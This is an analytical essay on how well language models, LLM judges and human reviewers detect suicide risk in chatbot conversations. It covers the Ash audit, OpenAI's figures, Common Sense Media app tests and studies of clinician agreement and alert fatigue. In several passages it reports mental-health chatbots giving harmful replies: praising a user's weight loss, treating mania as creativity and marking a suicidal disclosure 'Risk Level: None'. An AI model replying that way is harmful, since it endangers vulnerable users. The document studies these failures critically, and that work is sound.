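Language models can consider context that a word list ignores, and they often do well on synthetic text. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT models on 125 synthetic journal entries. An ensemble of several models identified entries that called for intervention with 94% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

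On the teenagers' real entries, GPT-4o mini had a specificity of over 98%, yet nearly two-thirds of its flags were false, mainly because the base rate was only about one entry in 230. At that base rate, only about 4% of the flags from a classifier with the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

Bloom and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the serious, current and first-person entries from those their word list had flagged. With each flagged entry, they gave the model up to 100 of the participant's other entries from the surrounding hours. It found 65% of the entries staff had put in that category, and 34% of its selections were correct. The two-stage method still distinguished participants with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from others better than the word list did alone. It could help a service decide which flags to read first, but discarding everything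 the model rejected would lose about a third of the serious entries.

Whole conversations provide more context, but the model has to find the relevant part. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 users' chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four psychologists and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, rated each user's risk on the same 16-item scale.

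With the best settings, the model identified 62% of the users the psychologists had rated high risk and 31% of those rated very high risk. Without worked examples in the prompt, those figures fell to 5% and 6%. The model's ratings barely changed when the researchers repeated that test, so consistency did not indicate accuracy. In one case, its output included both a patient's confirmation of having a suicide plan and the conclusion that the patient had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

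Those sensitivities may understate how useful the model would be for triage. Thomas and colleagues counted a rating as a miss even if it was only one level too low, and a service might still have read that conversation promptly. The model also received only five short excerpts for each question, though the users at very high risk had typically sent hundreds of messages.

Other recent tests suggest that severity affects how well models detect suicide risk. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), models sorted real helpline transcripts into two risk categories and had more trouble with milder suicidal thoughts than with high risk. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (2025) reports AUCs of about 0.73 for models assessing suicide risk from patients' written self-descriptions, and better results for detecting depression.

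A flag can also fail on severe cases because of irrelevant details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's health chatbot on invented patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, a banner with crisis resources appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained no test results, and in none of 16 when it included normal results. Across 14 versions of the cases, the banner appeared for only four, and it was less reliable when the patient had named a method.

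None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be much better at recognising jokes, indirect language and the relevance of earlier messages. But Bloom and colleagues note that some acute suicidal episodes may pass without the person typing anything about suicide.

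## Audits of AI support services in use

Cerebral assumed that messages its detector didn't flag were safe unless a colleague reported otherwise. When Slingshot AI audited its chatbot Ash, clinicians read a random sample of all conversations as well as those flagged by software. The company released Ash in July 2025 after 18 months of development with 50,000 test users, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). Slingshot AI describes Ash as a consumer wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships, but some users also tell it about suicidal thoughts.

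### How the Ash audit worked

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's live classifier had already screened the same conversations, so psychologists read only those that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. Two psychologists read each of these conversations, and a third settled disagreements.

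In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives the numbers at each step.

| Step in the audit | Conversations |
|---|---:|
| Sampled | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 |
| Flagged, but already caught by the live classifier | 456 |
| Flagged, missed by the classifier and read by clinicians | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 80 |
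| Confirmed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources | 77 |
| Confirmed, and the chatbot had not | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

The chatbot gave crisis resources in 96% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 of the classifier's catches were real, it caught at most 85% of the real cases that the judge found. Stamatis and colleagues argue for layered safety systems partly on these grounds, since Ash's classifier works without access to the chatbot's internal state or replies, and either one can act when the other doesn't.

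### Three failures out of how many?

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. They define their main measure as a share of clinician-confirmed cases, but the 800 are not all clinician-confirmed. Clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of them and never read the 456 that the classifier had caught.

| Group used as the denominator | Size | Failure rate |
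|---|---:|---:|
| All conversations the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged conversations the classifier missed | 344 | 0.87% |
| Confirmed cases the classifier missed | 80 | 3.8% |

Among all real cases that the judge found, the rate must lie between 0.56%, if all 456 were real, and 3.8%, if none were. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of the random sample, which suggests about 200 real cases in the 20,000 conversations. The rate would then be around 1.5%, which is still low but four times the published figure.

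Using all flagged conversations as the denominator also means the reported failure rate falls when the judge flags more harmless conversations. If it flags another 800, the rate halves, even though the chatbot's treatment of users hasn't improved.

### What six true cases can establish

None of these rates includes cases that the judge missed. When Slingshot AI first released the study, Insel called its figures a lower bound for this reason. The current version addresses the problem with the blinded random sample of 600. Clinicians found six true cases in that sample, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

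With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. Stamatis and colleagues call this a bound on the "false-negative rate", which in medicine normally means the share of true cases that a test misses. Their rate is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of those were true cases, so Ash could fail half the people who needed help without exceeding the bound. Across the 20,000 conversations, that would be 100 failures, whereas the clinicians found three.

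A calculation from the six true cases alone gives a slightly better answer. A chatbot that failed 39% of people at risk would have a 5% chance of getting all six right. The sample therefore makes a failure rate above 39% unlikely, but does little to show whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.

The judge's sensitivity of 100% was measured on the same six conversations. If its true sensitivity were 54%, the bottom of the 95% interval, the judge would have missed nearly as many true cases as it found. The missed cases would probably be the vaguer ones, which the chatbot might have been more likely to misread too. The chatbot succeeded in 77 of the 80 cases the judge found, but it can't be assumed to have done as well in any the judge missed.

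Stamatis and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a random sample can only detect reasonably common failures and may miss rare but serious ones, and that the 0.5% is an upper bound, not an estimate of how many cases the system catches. To bring the upper bound on failures down to 5% of true cases, clinicians would need to review about 60 such cases and find no failures, which at Ash's base rate means reading about 6,000 random transcripts.

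### A threshold set by the clinicians' workload

Between September and December, Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold for review from one flag in four runs to three flags in four, because the psychologists couldn't keep up. The 344 transcripts from both batches would take each psychologist about 57 hours to read at ten minutes each. A service that checked a million conversations and sent the same share for review would have about 17,000 to read.

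Raising the threshold excluded conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. The psychologists had read that group in September, so Stamatis and colleagues could use it to check the new rule. The whole audit found three conversations without crisis resources, so the September group contained at most three. In the random sample, the judge had also flagged all six true cases at least three times out of four. If December's users resembled September's, the stricter rule probably missed fewer than ten failures among 10,000 conversations.

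That is decent evidence for the new threshold, but it only covers conversations that the judge flagged at least once. If the judge consistently misreads a kind of remark, it won't flag the conversation in any of the four runs, and neither rule will send it to a psychologist.

The judge's instructions, which Stamatis and colleagues publish, make some such misses likely. The instructions describe false alarms as "deeply harmful" because a flag distresses users and damages their trust. This is a sensible concern for a live system, but users don't see the flags in an audit after the fact, so a false alarm takes up only the psychologists' time. An audit designed to find missed cases could use a judge that flags conversations more readily if it had more people to read them.

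The instructions also say that someone who has passive thoughts of death, but promises not to act and is seeking help, should usually not be flagged. Insel notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. If the psychologists applied the same rule, they would not count such a conversation as a missed case even after reading it. Owen, the invented user who found a new home for his dog, might have been flagged, since the instructions list giving away possessions as a direct warning sign.

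### Who ran the audit, and what it counted as success

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth, Malgaroli, has received research funding from it. Stamatis and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the analysis, but company employees designed the study and handled the data, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. The company keeps the transcripts private to protect users. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't use them to repeat the work, and readers have to rely on the company's account of what the conversations contained.

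The 20,000 conversations came only from people who had opted in to research. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or how they use the app. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may be especially unwilling to share a transcript. The random sample was drawn from the same 20,000 conversations, so it can't correct for this.

The audit counted any display of crisis resources as a success. No clinician read the 456 conversations with a banner, so a careless chatbot reply beneath the banner would not have affected the result. Insel finds little evidence that displaying a crisis line helps. In the only study of uptake that Insel describes, about a third of users said they would follow through, but the researchers didn't verify whether anyone called.

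Stamatis and colleagues argue that other people's tests can mislead when they judge a reply only by whether it contains a hotline number, because a good clinical response to someone describing past suicidal thoughts may not need a crisis script. The argument also applies to their own main measure. They say that they evaluated Ash's safety behaviour, not whether it helps people get better, and that their method would need new validation before being used for mania, delusions or eating disorders.

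The researchers could not identify users from the transcripts. This protected privacy but also meant that a psychologist who found one of the three failures could not contact the person.

### What OpenAI publishes about ChatGPT

OpenAI published its rates of risk for suicide and two other concerns in October 2025. The last column applies those rates to 800 million weekly users, Insel's approximate figure.

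| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The three groups overlap, so the columns can't be added up. The suicide figures also use two definitions. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Neither can be compared directly with Ash's 1%, which is a share of conversations.

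A random sample the size of Ash's would be of little use at these rates. If clinicians read everything that 600 random ChatGPT users wrote in a week, there would be a 41% chance that no user had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a 66% chance that none had shown signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it supplements real-world measurements with tests built from deliberately difficult examples, partly because such conversations are rare.

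These rates measure how many people may be at risk, not how many get a poor reply. For poor replies, OpenAI reports only a relative change. It estimates that, in real use, an update to its GPT-5 model reduced by 65% the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. If 20% of replies fell short before the update, 7% would afterwards, and if 5% did, 1.75% would. Counting one reply for each of the 1.2 million users, that would leave 84,000 poor replies a week in the first case and 21,000 in the second.

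Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found that 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose examples that were likely to make the model fail. The remaining 9% therefore can't be used to estimate how many people at risk received a reply that fell short. OpenAI had also replaced this model as ChatGPT's default by May 2026.

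OpenAI's estimates depend on its own detection system. The company says that ways to detect these conversations are still being researched and that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve. A future rise could mean that more people are in distress or only that detection has improved. Anthropic runs a similar classifier on its chatbot Claude that also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so flags do not give a count of people at risk.

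### Independent audits with test accounts

Outsiders can't access a company's transcripts, so they usually pose as users. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports one such audit, conducted with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab between January and April 2026. Researchers created accounts for children aged 8 to 15 on five mental health apps and had more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions, from anxiety to psychosis. The psychiatrists reviewed all the transcripts.

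In the three consumer apps, they most often found a failure they call "missed breadcrumbs". A tester would mention several things that were ambiguous alone but alarming together, such as rapid weight loss, stomach pain after eating and a fixation on a target weight. The apps answered each remark separately. Wysa, which has more than six million users, praised the weight loss as an achievement. It also treated signs of mania as creativity or enthusiasm. A reviewer looking for suicidal language would have missed these failures, as would the Ash audit, because it covered only suicide and self-harm.

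Wysa responded when it detected a crisis, but the user could dismiss the response by selecting "You misunderstood". The app then moved to another topic without asking anything further or recording the concern. If staff had reviewed only conversations with an unresolved crisis flag, they might never have seen these exchanges.

Two apps that schools provide to their pupils did much better. Alongside uses a chatbot and alerts school staff to elevated risk, while at Sonar human coaches write to pupils with help from AI. In simulated crises on both, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But Alongside marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor checking the dashboard could have missed it. When Alongside does escalate, the counsellor sees the pupil's answers to a set of structured questions and not the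 earlier chat. This protects the pupil's privacy, but the counsellor can't see any hints of risk in that chat.

Common Sense Media's tests can show that these failures happen, but not how often real users encounter them, because its researchers chose what to say, used a single account on most of the apps, and deliberately moved from everyday problems to severe ones. The Ash audit used real conversations and could estimate rates, but its small random sample contained few difficult cases. Earkick and Youper, which together reported more than three million users, disappeared from app stores during Common Sense Media's testing.

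General chatbots have had a similar audit. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with adversarial conversations in English and French, based on categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. It distinguished between the consumer websites and the developer versions, which can lack the safeguards of the finished product. The same distinction applies to Ash, because Stamatis and colleagues ran its chatbot without the classifier or the banner in the laboratory tests that accompanied their audit. Those results therefore describe the model and not the whole app.

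Such checks remain uncommon. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots lack incident reporting and independent, verifiable safety testing.

### Harm that builds over many conversations

All these audits judge messages or conversations, but a person may get worse over weeks. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that safety checks are badly matched to how harm develops. A minority of users seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people. This can happen without any single reply being unsafe, so a reviewer who grades transcripts one at a time could pass them all.

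This argument contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that signs of danger can be spread so thinly across conversations that no single transcript reveals them. The other is that the conversations themselves make the person's condition worse.

The claim about scattered signs has good support. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT safety summaries of earlier conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in difficult suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations. The company doesn't give the starting rate, and it designed the tests to need this kind of memory, but an improvement that large would be hard to explain if the earlier conversations held no useful information. The summaries are imperfect, scoring 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

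Common Sense Media found the same weakness from the user's side. On the consumer apps, a tester who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could start a new chat as if they had never mentioned them. Wysa asked one tester to make a safety plan and couldn't find it later the same day. Ash has some protection, because its judge receives summaries of the user's earlier sessions. But the judge is instructed to use them only as background and to base any flag on the current session. After the live classifier confirms a risk, Ash's extra monitoring lasts at most five turns and ends with the session.

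Stamatis and colleagues chose this rule because a judge that flags someone today for being suicidal last year will produce many false alarms, and the psychologists already had too many. But an audit that follows this rule will tend to miss a slow decline in which each session is only slightly worse than the last.

The evidence that conversations cause the decline is weaker, and much of it concerns their length. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, a psychologist at Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay to improve their models, says that chatbots' advice tends to get worse in long conversations. Mpathic had tested six models in 300 role plays about suicide and found that they handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. But those role plays lasted only 10 to 15 turns, while Morrin describes harmful spirals that last hundreds of exchanges. Morrin also cites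 surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but people who are getting worse may turn to chatbots more. The Virginia report finds little evidence so far that chatbots generally cause emotional harm.

Some findings are more favorable. Anthropic found that people who talked to Claude about personal problems typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. In a company study of Ash, users active on more days had a greater reduction in depression, according to The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*. Newer models may also drift less. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for being likely to cause failures.

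None of this rules out gradual harm to a minority. Someone can leave each conversation feeling better and still sleep less and see fewer friends every week, and a person whose delusions are growing may sound delighted. The Ash study had no control group, half of its participants improved little or not at all, and people who felt worse may have used the app on fewer days because it wasn't helping. Users could also improve on average even if one in a thousand were seriously harmed.

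Random sampling of conversations is a poor way to find that user. If someone has 40 conversations over two months and reviewers read a random 3% of all conversations, there is a 30% chance that they read none of the 40 and a 37% chance that they read exactly one. Even if they read two or more, the transcripts will probably be mixed in with other users' and seem unrelated, and different reviewers may read them.

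Reviewers could instead choose users at random and read all of their conversations. The same 600 transcripts would then cover 15 people with 40 conversations each. Reviewers would be much more likely to notice a decline, but with so few people, the true share of users affected could still be as high as 18% even if none of the 15 showed a decline. Software could help by comparing each user's recent conversations with earlier ones and passing the largest changes to a clinician. However, the service would have to keep sensitive records for longer, and someone would still have to check a sample of the users the software didn't flag.

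Even a complete set of transcripts may not show whether a user is deteriorating. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link the transcripts to hospital admissions and self-harm in the patients' health records. Researchers could also ask people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief and how strongly they want to keep chatting, then find out how they slept that night.

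## How reliable and attentive the reviewers are

What a review catches depends on how the clinician reads the transcript. A colleague might judge Owen's remark about the dog differently, and the same psychologist might miss it at the end of a long queue. In the study of guardrailed AMIE, experienced physicians read every case and still let many problems through. Researchers have measured how often clinicians disagree about chatbot conversations, but most of the evidence on lapses in attention comes from hospitals, airports and laboratories.

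### How far clinicians agreed in VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and an LLM judge scores the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the judge's scores against those of six clinicians from Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

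Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. They assessed whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. On each question, they could rate the chatbot's behaviour as "best practice", imperfect but unlikely to hurt anyone, or "high potential for harm", or mark the question as not applicable.

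All three reviewers chose the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, or 75%. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.70.

The clinicians disagreed most often about guidance to human care, at 34% of the time. Across all five questions, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring rules partly explain this, because a single serious fault decides the rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot failed to encourage the user to turn to someone they trust, and another thinks a passing mention was enough, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

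Each simulated user also had an assigned level of suicide risk, which the clinicians judged from the conversation. They chose the assigned level in 149 of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they chose a lower one. The language model's messages may have conveyed less risk than assigned, or the clinicians may have underestimated the risk.

When GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. But the four models Bentley and colleagues tested as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the 106 ratings that most clinicians marked "high potential for harm". A judge that agrees well with clinicians overall can therefore still miss a substantial share of the failures they consider most serious.

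Other clinicians might agree less. The six worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated the agreement.

### Why 97% agreement can mean little

Stamatis and colleagues report that the two psychologists who read the flagged Ash conversations agreed on 332 of 343 (97%). Pairs of VERA-MH clinicians agreed on 83% of ratings. Some of the difference comes from the task, since the Ash psychologists mainly had to decide whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. But raw percentages also include chance agreement, which can account for nearly all agreement when true cases are rare.

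Two reviewers can have 98% raw agreement without agreeing on a single missed escalation. If they read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks a different ten as missed escalations, they disagree about 20 and agree that the other 980 are fine.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

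Two reviewers each mark 1% of conversations and pass 99%. By chance alone, they would both mark 0.01% of the conversations and both pass 98.01%, so their expected agreement is 98.02%.

| Conversations both reviewers marked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 10 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| 5 of 10 | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| 9 of 10 | 99.8% | 0.90 |

In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the LLM judge and the clinicians agreed on 99.2%. The agreement expected by chance was 97.2%, so kappa was about 0.70. If the judge had missed one of the six true cases, kappa would have dropped to 0.62 while raw agreement stayed at 99%.

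The psychologists' 97% agreement is much stronger after correcting for chance. They confirmed about 23% of the conversations that software had flagged, so chance would have produced only about 64% agreement, and kappa was roughly 0.91. But they might agree less often about vaguer remarks that the software didn't flag.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair". OpenAI doesn't give the share of replies they rejected. If they rejected half, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rejected one in five, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28, and the lower figure is barely better than chance.

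### Experts with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement among three psychiatrists. The psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented users, scoring eight qualities such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5. Although they had first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error.

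Interviews showed that the psychiatrists were applying different standards. One gave 92% of replies a 2 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because few of them reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

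Scores varied most for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise this greater disagreement on the most dangerous topics, but the gap was only about 0.14 points.

The low reliability figures also somewhat overstate the disagreement. If most replies are of similar quality, even small differences of opinion can be larger than the differences between replies, which lowers reliability, much as rare cases lower kappa. On average, a psychiatrist's score was about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores.

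The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as a sign of danger. The strictest psychiatrist's scores averaged above 4.7 on both harm scales, which could mean that almost all the replies were safe or that almost all were dangerous.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 488 ratings from a larger group of 27 clinicians, who judged how concerning chatbot replies were in simulated conversations. Ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41 between two clinicians and at 0.49 between a clinician and an LLM judge. The higher correlation doesn't make the judge more accurate than a clinician. A judge that perfectly tracked the clinicians' shared view would correlate at about 0.64 with each of them (the square root of 0.41), so this one still departed from that view.

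Clinicians agree with each other more when the question is concrete. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, reanalysed ratings in which three clinicians had checked chatbot replies for specific features. The table compares their results with those of the other studies, which all concern replies about mental health.

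| What clinicians judged | Study | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---:|
| Whether a reply names a specific resource | Judd and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Five safety questions with written criteria | Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Whether a reply explicitly recognises the risk | Judd and colleagues | 0.64 |
| How concerning a reply is | Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.31 |
| Eight qualities, each scored from 1 to 5 | Jafari and colleagues | 0.09 to 0.30 |

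The studies used different statistics, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Clear criteria may matter more than the reviewer's expertise. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on replies to users with psychosis. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the raters were not specialists.

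However, reviewers can agree on a narrow question because it leaves out what matters, as the Ash audit's test for crisis resources does. They can also agree because both overlooked the same remark. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't estimate how many failures both the software and the clinicians missed.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts as the number of alerts or the share of false ones grows. Cerebral's crisis specialists received about 25 alerts a day, and two-thirds were real. The best measurements of alert fatigue come from general medicine, where alerts are often much less useful.

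In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and accepted about one in five. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

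Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for these low rates. Clinicians might be overloaded by alerts that tell them little, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen for months.

The results fitted overload better. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, so two more per visit would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

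Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time, but this is weaker evidence because there were so few reminders. Ancker and colleagues, however, cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The study compared clinicians without changing what any of them saw, so other differences between them may explain some of the pattern. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode its repeats 88% of the time, but the study didn't assess whether the ignored reminders deserved attention, and the clinicians may often have been right.

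If the findings carry over to support conversations, uninformative flags may reduce reviewers' attention more than the number of transcripts does. A user who often writes about self-harm from years ago could trigger the same flag every night. Grouping those flags into one case would save the reviewer from reading each one, but the service would still need a way to detect when one night's conversation was different.

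Asking reviewers whether they feel fatigued may not reveal inattention, because someone who has stopped looking at alerts may not feel tired of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those with fewer than ten. But in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interviewee reported no fatigue because staff no longer relied on their ineffective alerts.

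### Interrupting and passive alerts

How a system presents an alert can matter as much as how many alerts it sends. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Software used health records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a passive notice in the patient's summary panel.

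| | Pop-up | Passive notice | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | not measured |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better, but most clinicians who saw it still chose not to assess the patient. Of the 121 who chose to, only about half recorded an assessment in the notes. The passive notice did worse than no alert had the year before. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no reason to think the notice helped.

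The trial also can't show that the pop-up made patients safer. The risk estimates implied about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days, and Walsh and colleagues found none in the records of either group. Either the estimates were much too high or some attempts weren't recorded. If the estimates were too high, clinicians who dismissed the pop-up may have judged their patients correctly.

A reviewer who only reads flagged transcripts has fewer competing demands than a neurologist in the middle of an appointment. The trial is more relevant to a therapist on a text platform or a school counsellor with a dashboard, who has to review flags alongside other work. A coloured label they can ignore may have very little effect on them.

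### When almost every transcript is fine

A reviewer who reads a random sample has few alerts to tire of, but may miss problems because they seldom see one. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Experience doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

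When targets are rare, searchers become less willing to report a target, decide more quickly that none is present, and look directly at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was easy.

No experiment appears to have shown the effect in people reading conversations. The studies listed in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* used letters, X-rayed bags, faces, fingerprints and medical images. Research on phishing comes closer because it involves text, but half of the emails in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* were fake. Its authors explain that a realistic proportion would have required participants to assess far more emails. Likewise, at a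 base rate of 1%, a reader would have to read about 5,000 support transcripts to encounter 50 at-risk conversations, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each.

Reading a transcript also differs from searching an X-ray image for a weapon. A reader usually follows a conversation in order, while a searcher can stop before looking at the right part of the image. But readers skim, and someone who expects to find nothing may need stronger evidence before calling an ambiguous remark dangerous. This reluctance involves judgement rather than visual search, so it could plausibly affect people reading transcripts.

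If reviewers miss more at-risk conversations when such conversations are rare, random samples will make safety systems look better than they are. In the elusion test, clinicians read 2,400 unflagged conversations, found ten at risk and estimated that the flag caught 60% of cases. If they had missed four in ten of the at-risk conversations, the sample would have contained about 17, and the flag would have caught about 47% of cases. Reviewers of flagged transcripts would probably miss a smaller share, because they find true cases much more often.

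Remedies for misses have had mixed results, and all were tested in visual tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling searchers whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms.

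In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) tried a similar approach with people labelling images of blood cells online. One in five images had the abnormality they were looking for. People missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images with known answers contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

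A review service could add transcripts with known problems to the queue in the same way. This would remind reviewers what a failure looks like and measure how many they miss, but it may not work better than having a second person read each transcript. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states in its full title that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. An easier step is to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts without labels, as the Illinois court's protocol does with documents. In the earlier stratified sample, 3.8% of the mixed transcripts would be at-risk, compared with 0.4% of the unflagged ones alone.

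### Whether a machine's label changes the reading

Removing the labels also protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated assessment over one's own judgement. A "high risk" label may lead a reviewer to read danger into an innocent remark. If the label is "Risk Level: None", as Alongside's dashboard showed for a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the reviewer may skim or skip the conversation. This is usually the worse mistake for the user, because nobody may look at the conversation again.

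Evidence from mental health conversations is thin. The psychologists in the Ash audit were willing to overrule the software, rejecting 264 of the 344 flagged conversations they read. The audit also allows a rough comparison between reviewers who knew a conversation's status and reviewers who didn't. In December, psychologists confirmed 35 of the 68 flagged conversations in their queue, or 51%. In the random sample, clinicians who couldn't see the software's verdicts confirmed 6 of the 11 conversations it had flagged under the same rule, or 55%.

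Those similar rates suggest that the flags did not strongly sway the psychologists, but eleven conversations are too few to rule out a considerable effect. The groups also differed, because the December queue left out any conversation that the live classifier had already caught. The comparison covers only flagged conversations, so it does not show how carefully reviewers read transcripts that software has cleared.

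The AMIE study in general medicine leaves the same question open. Physicians started from the AI's finished diagnosis and usually left its quality unchanged. They may have deferred to the AI, or its diagnosis may have been right. To tell which, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians who made a diagnosis from the transcript before seeing the AI's.

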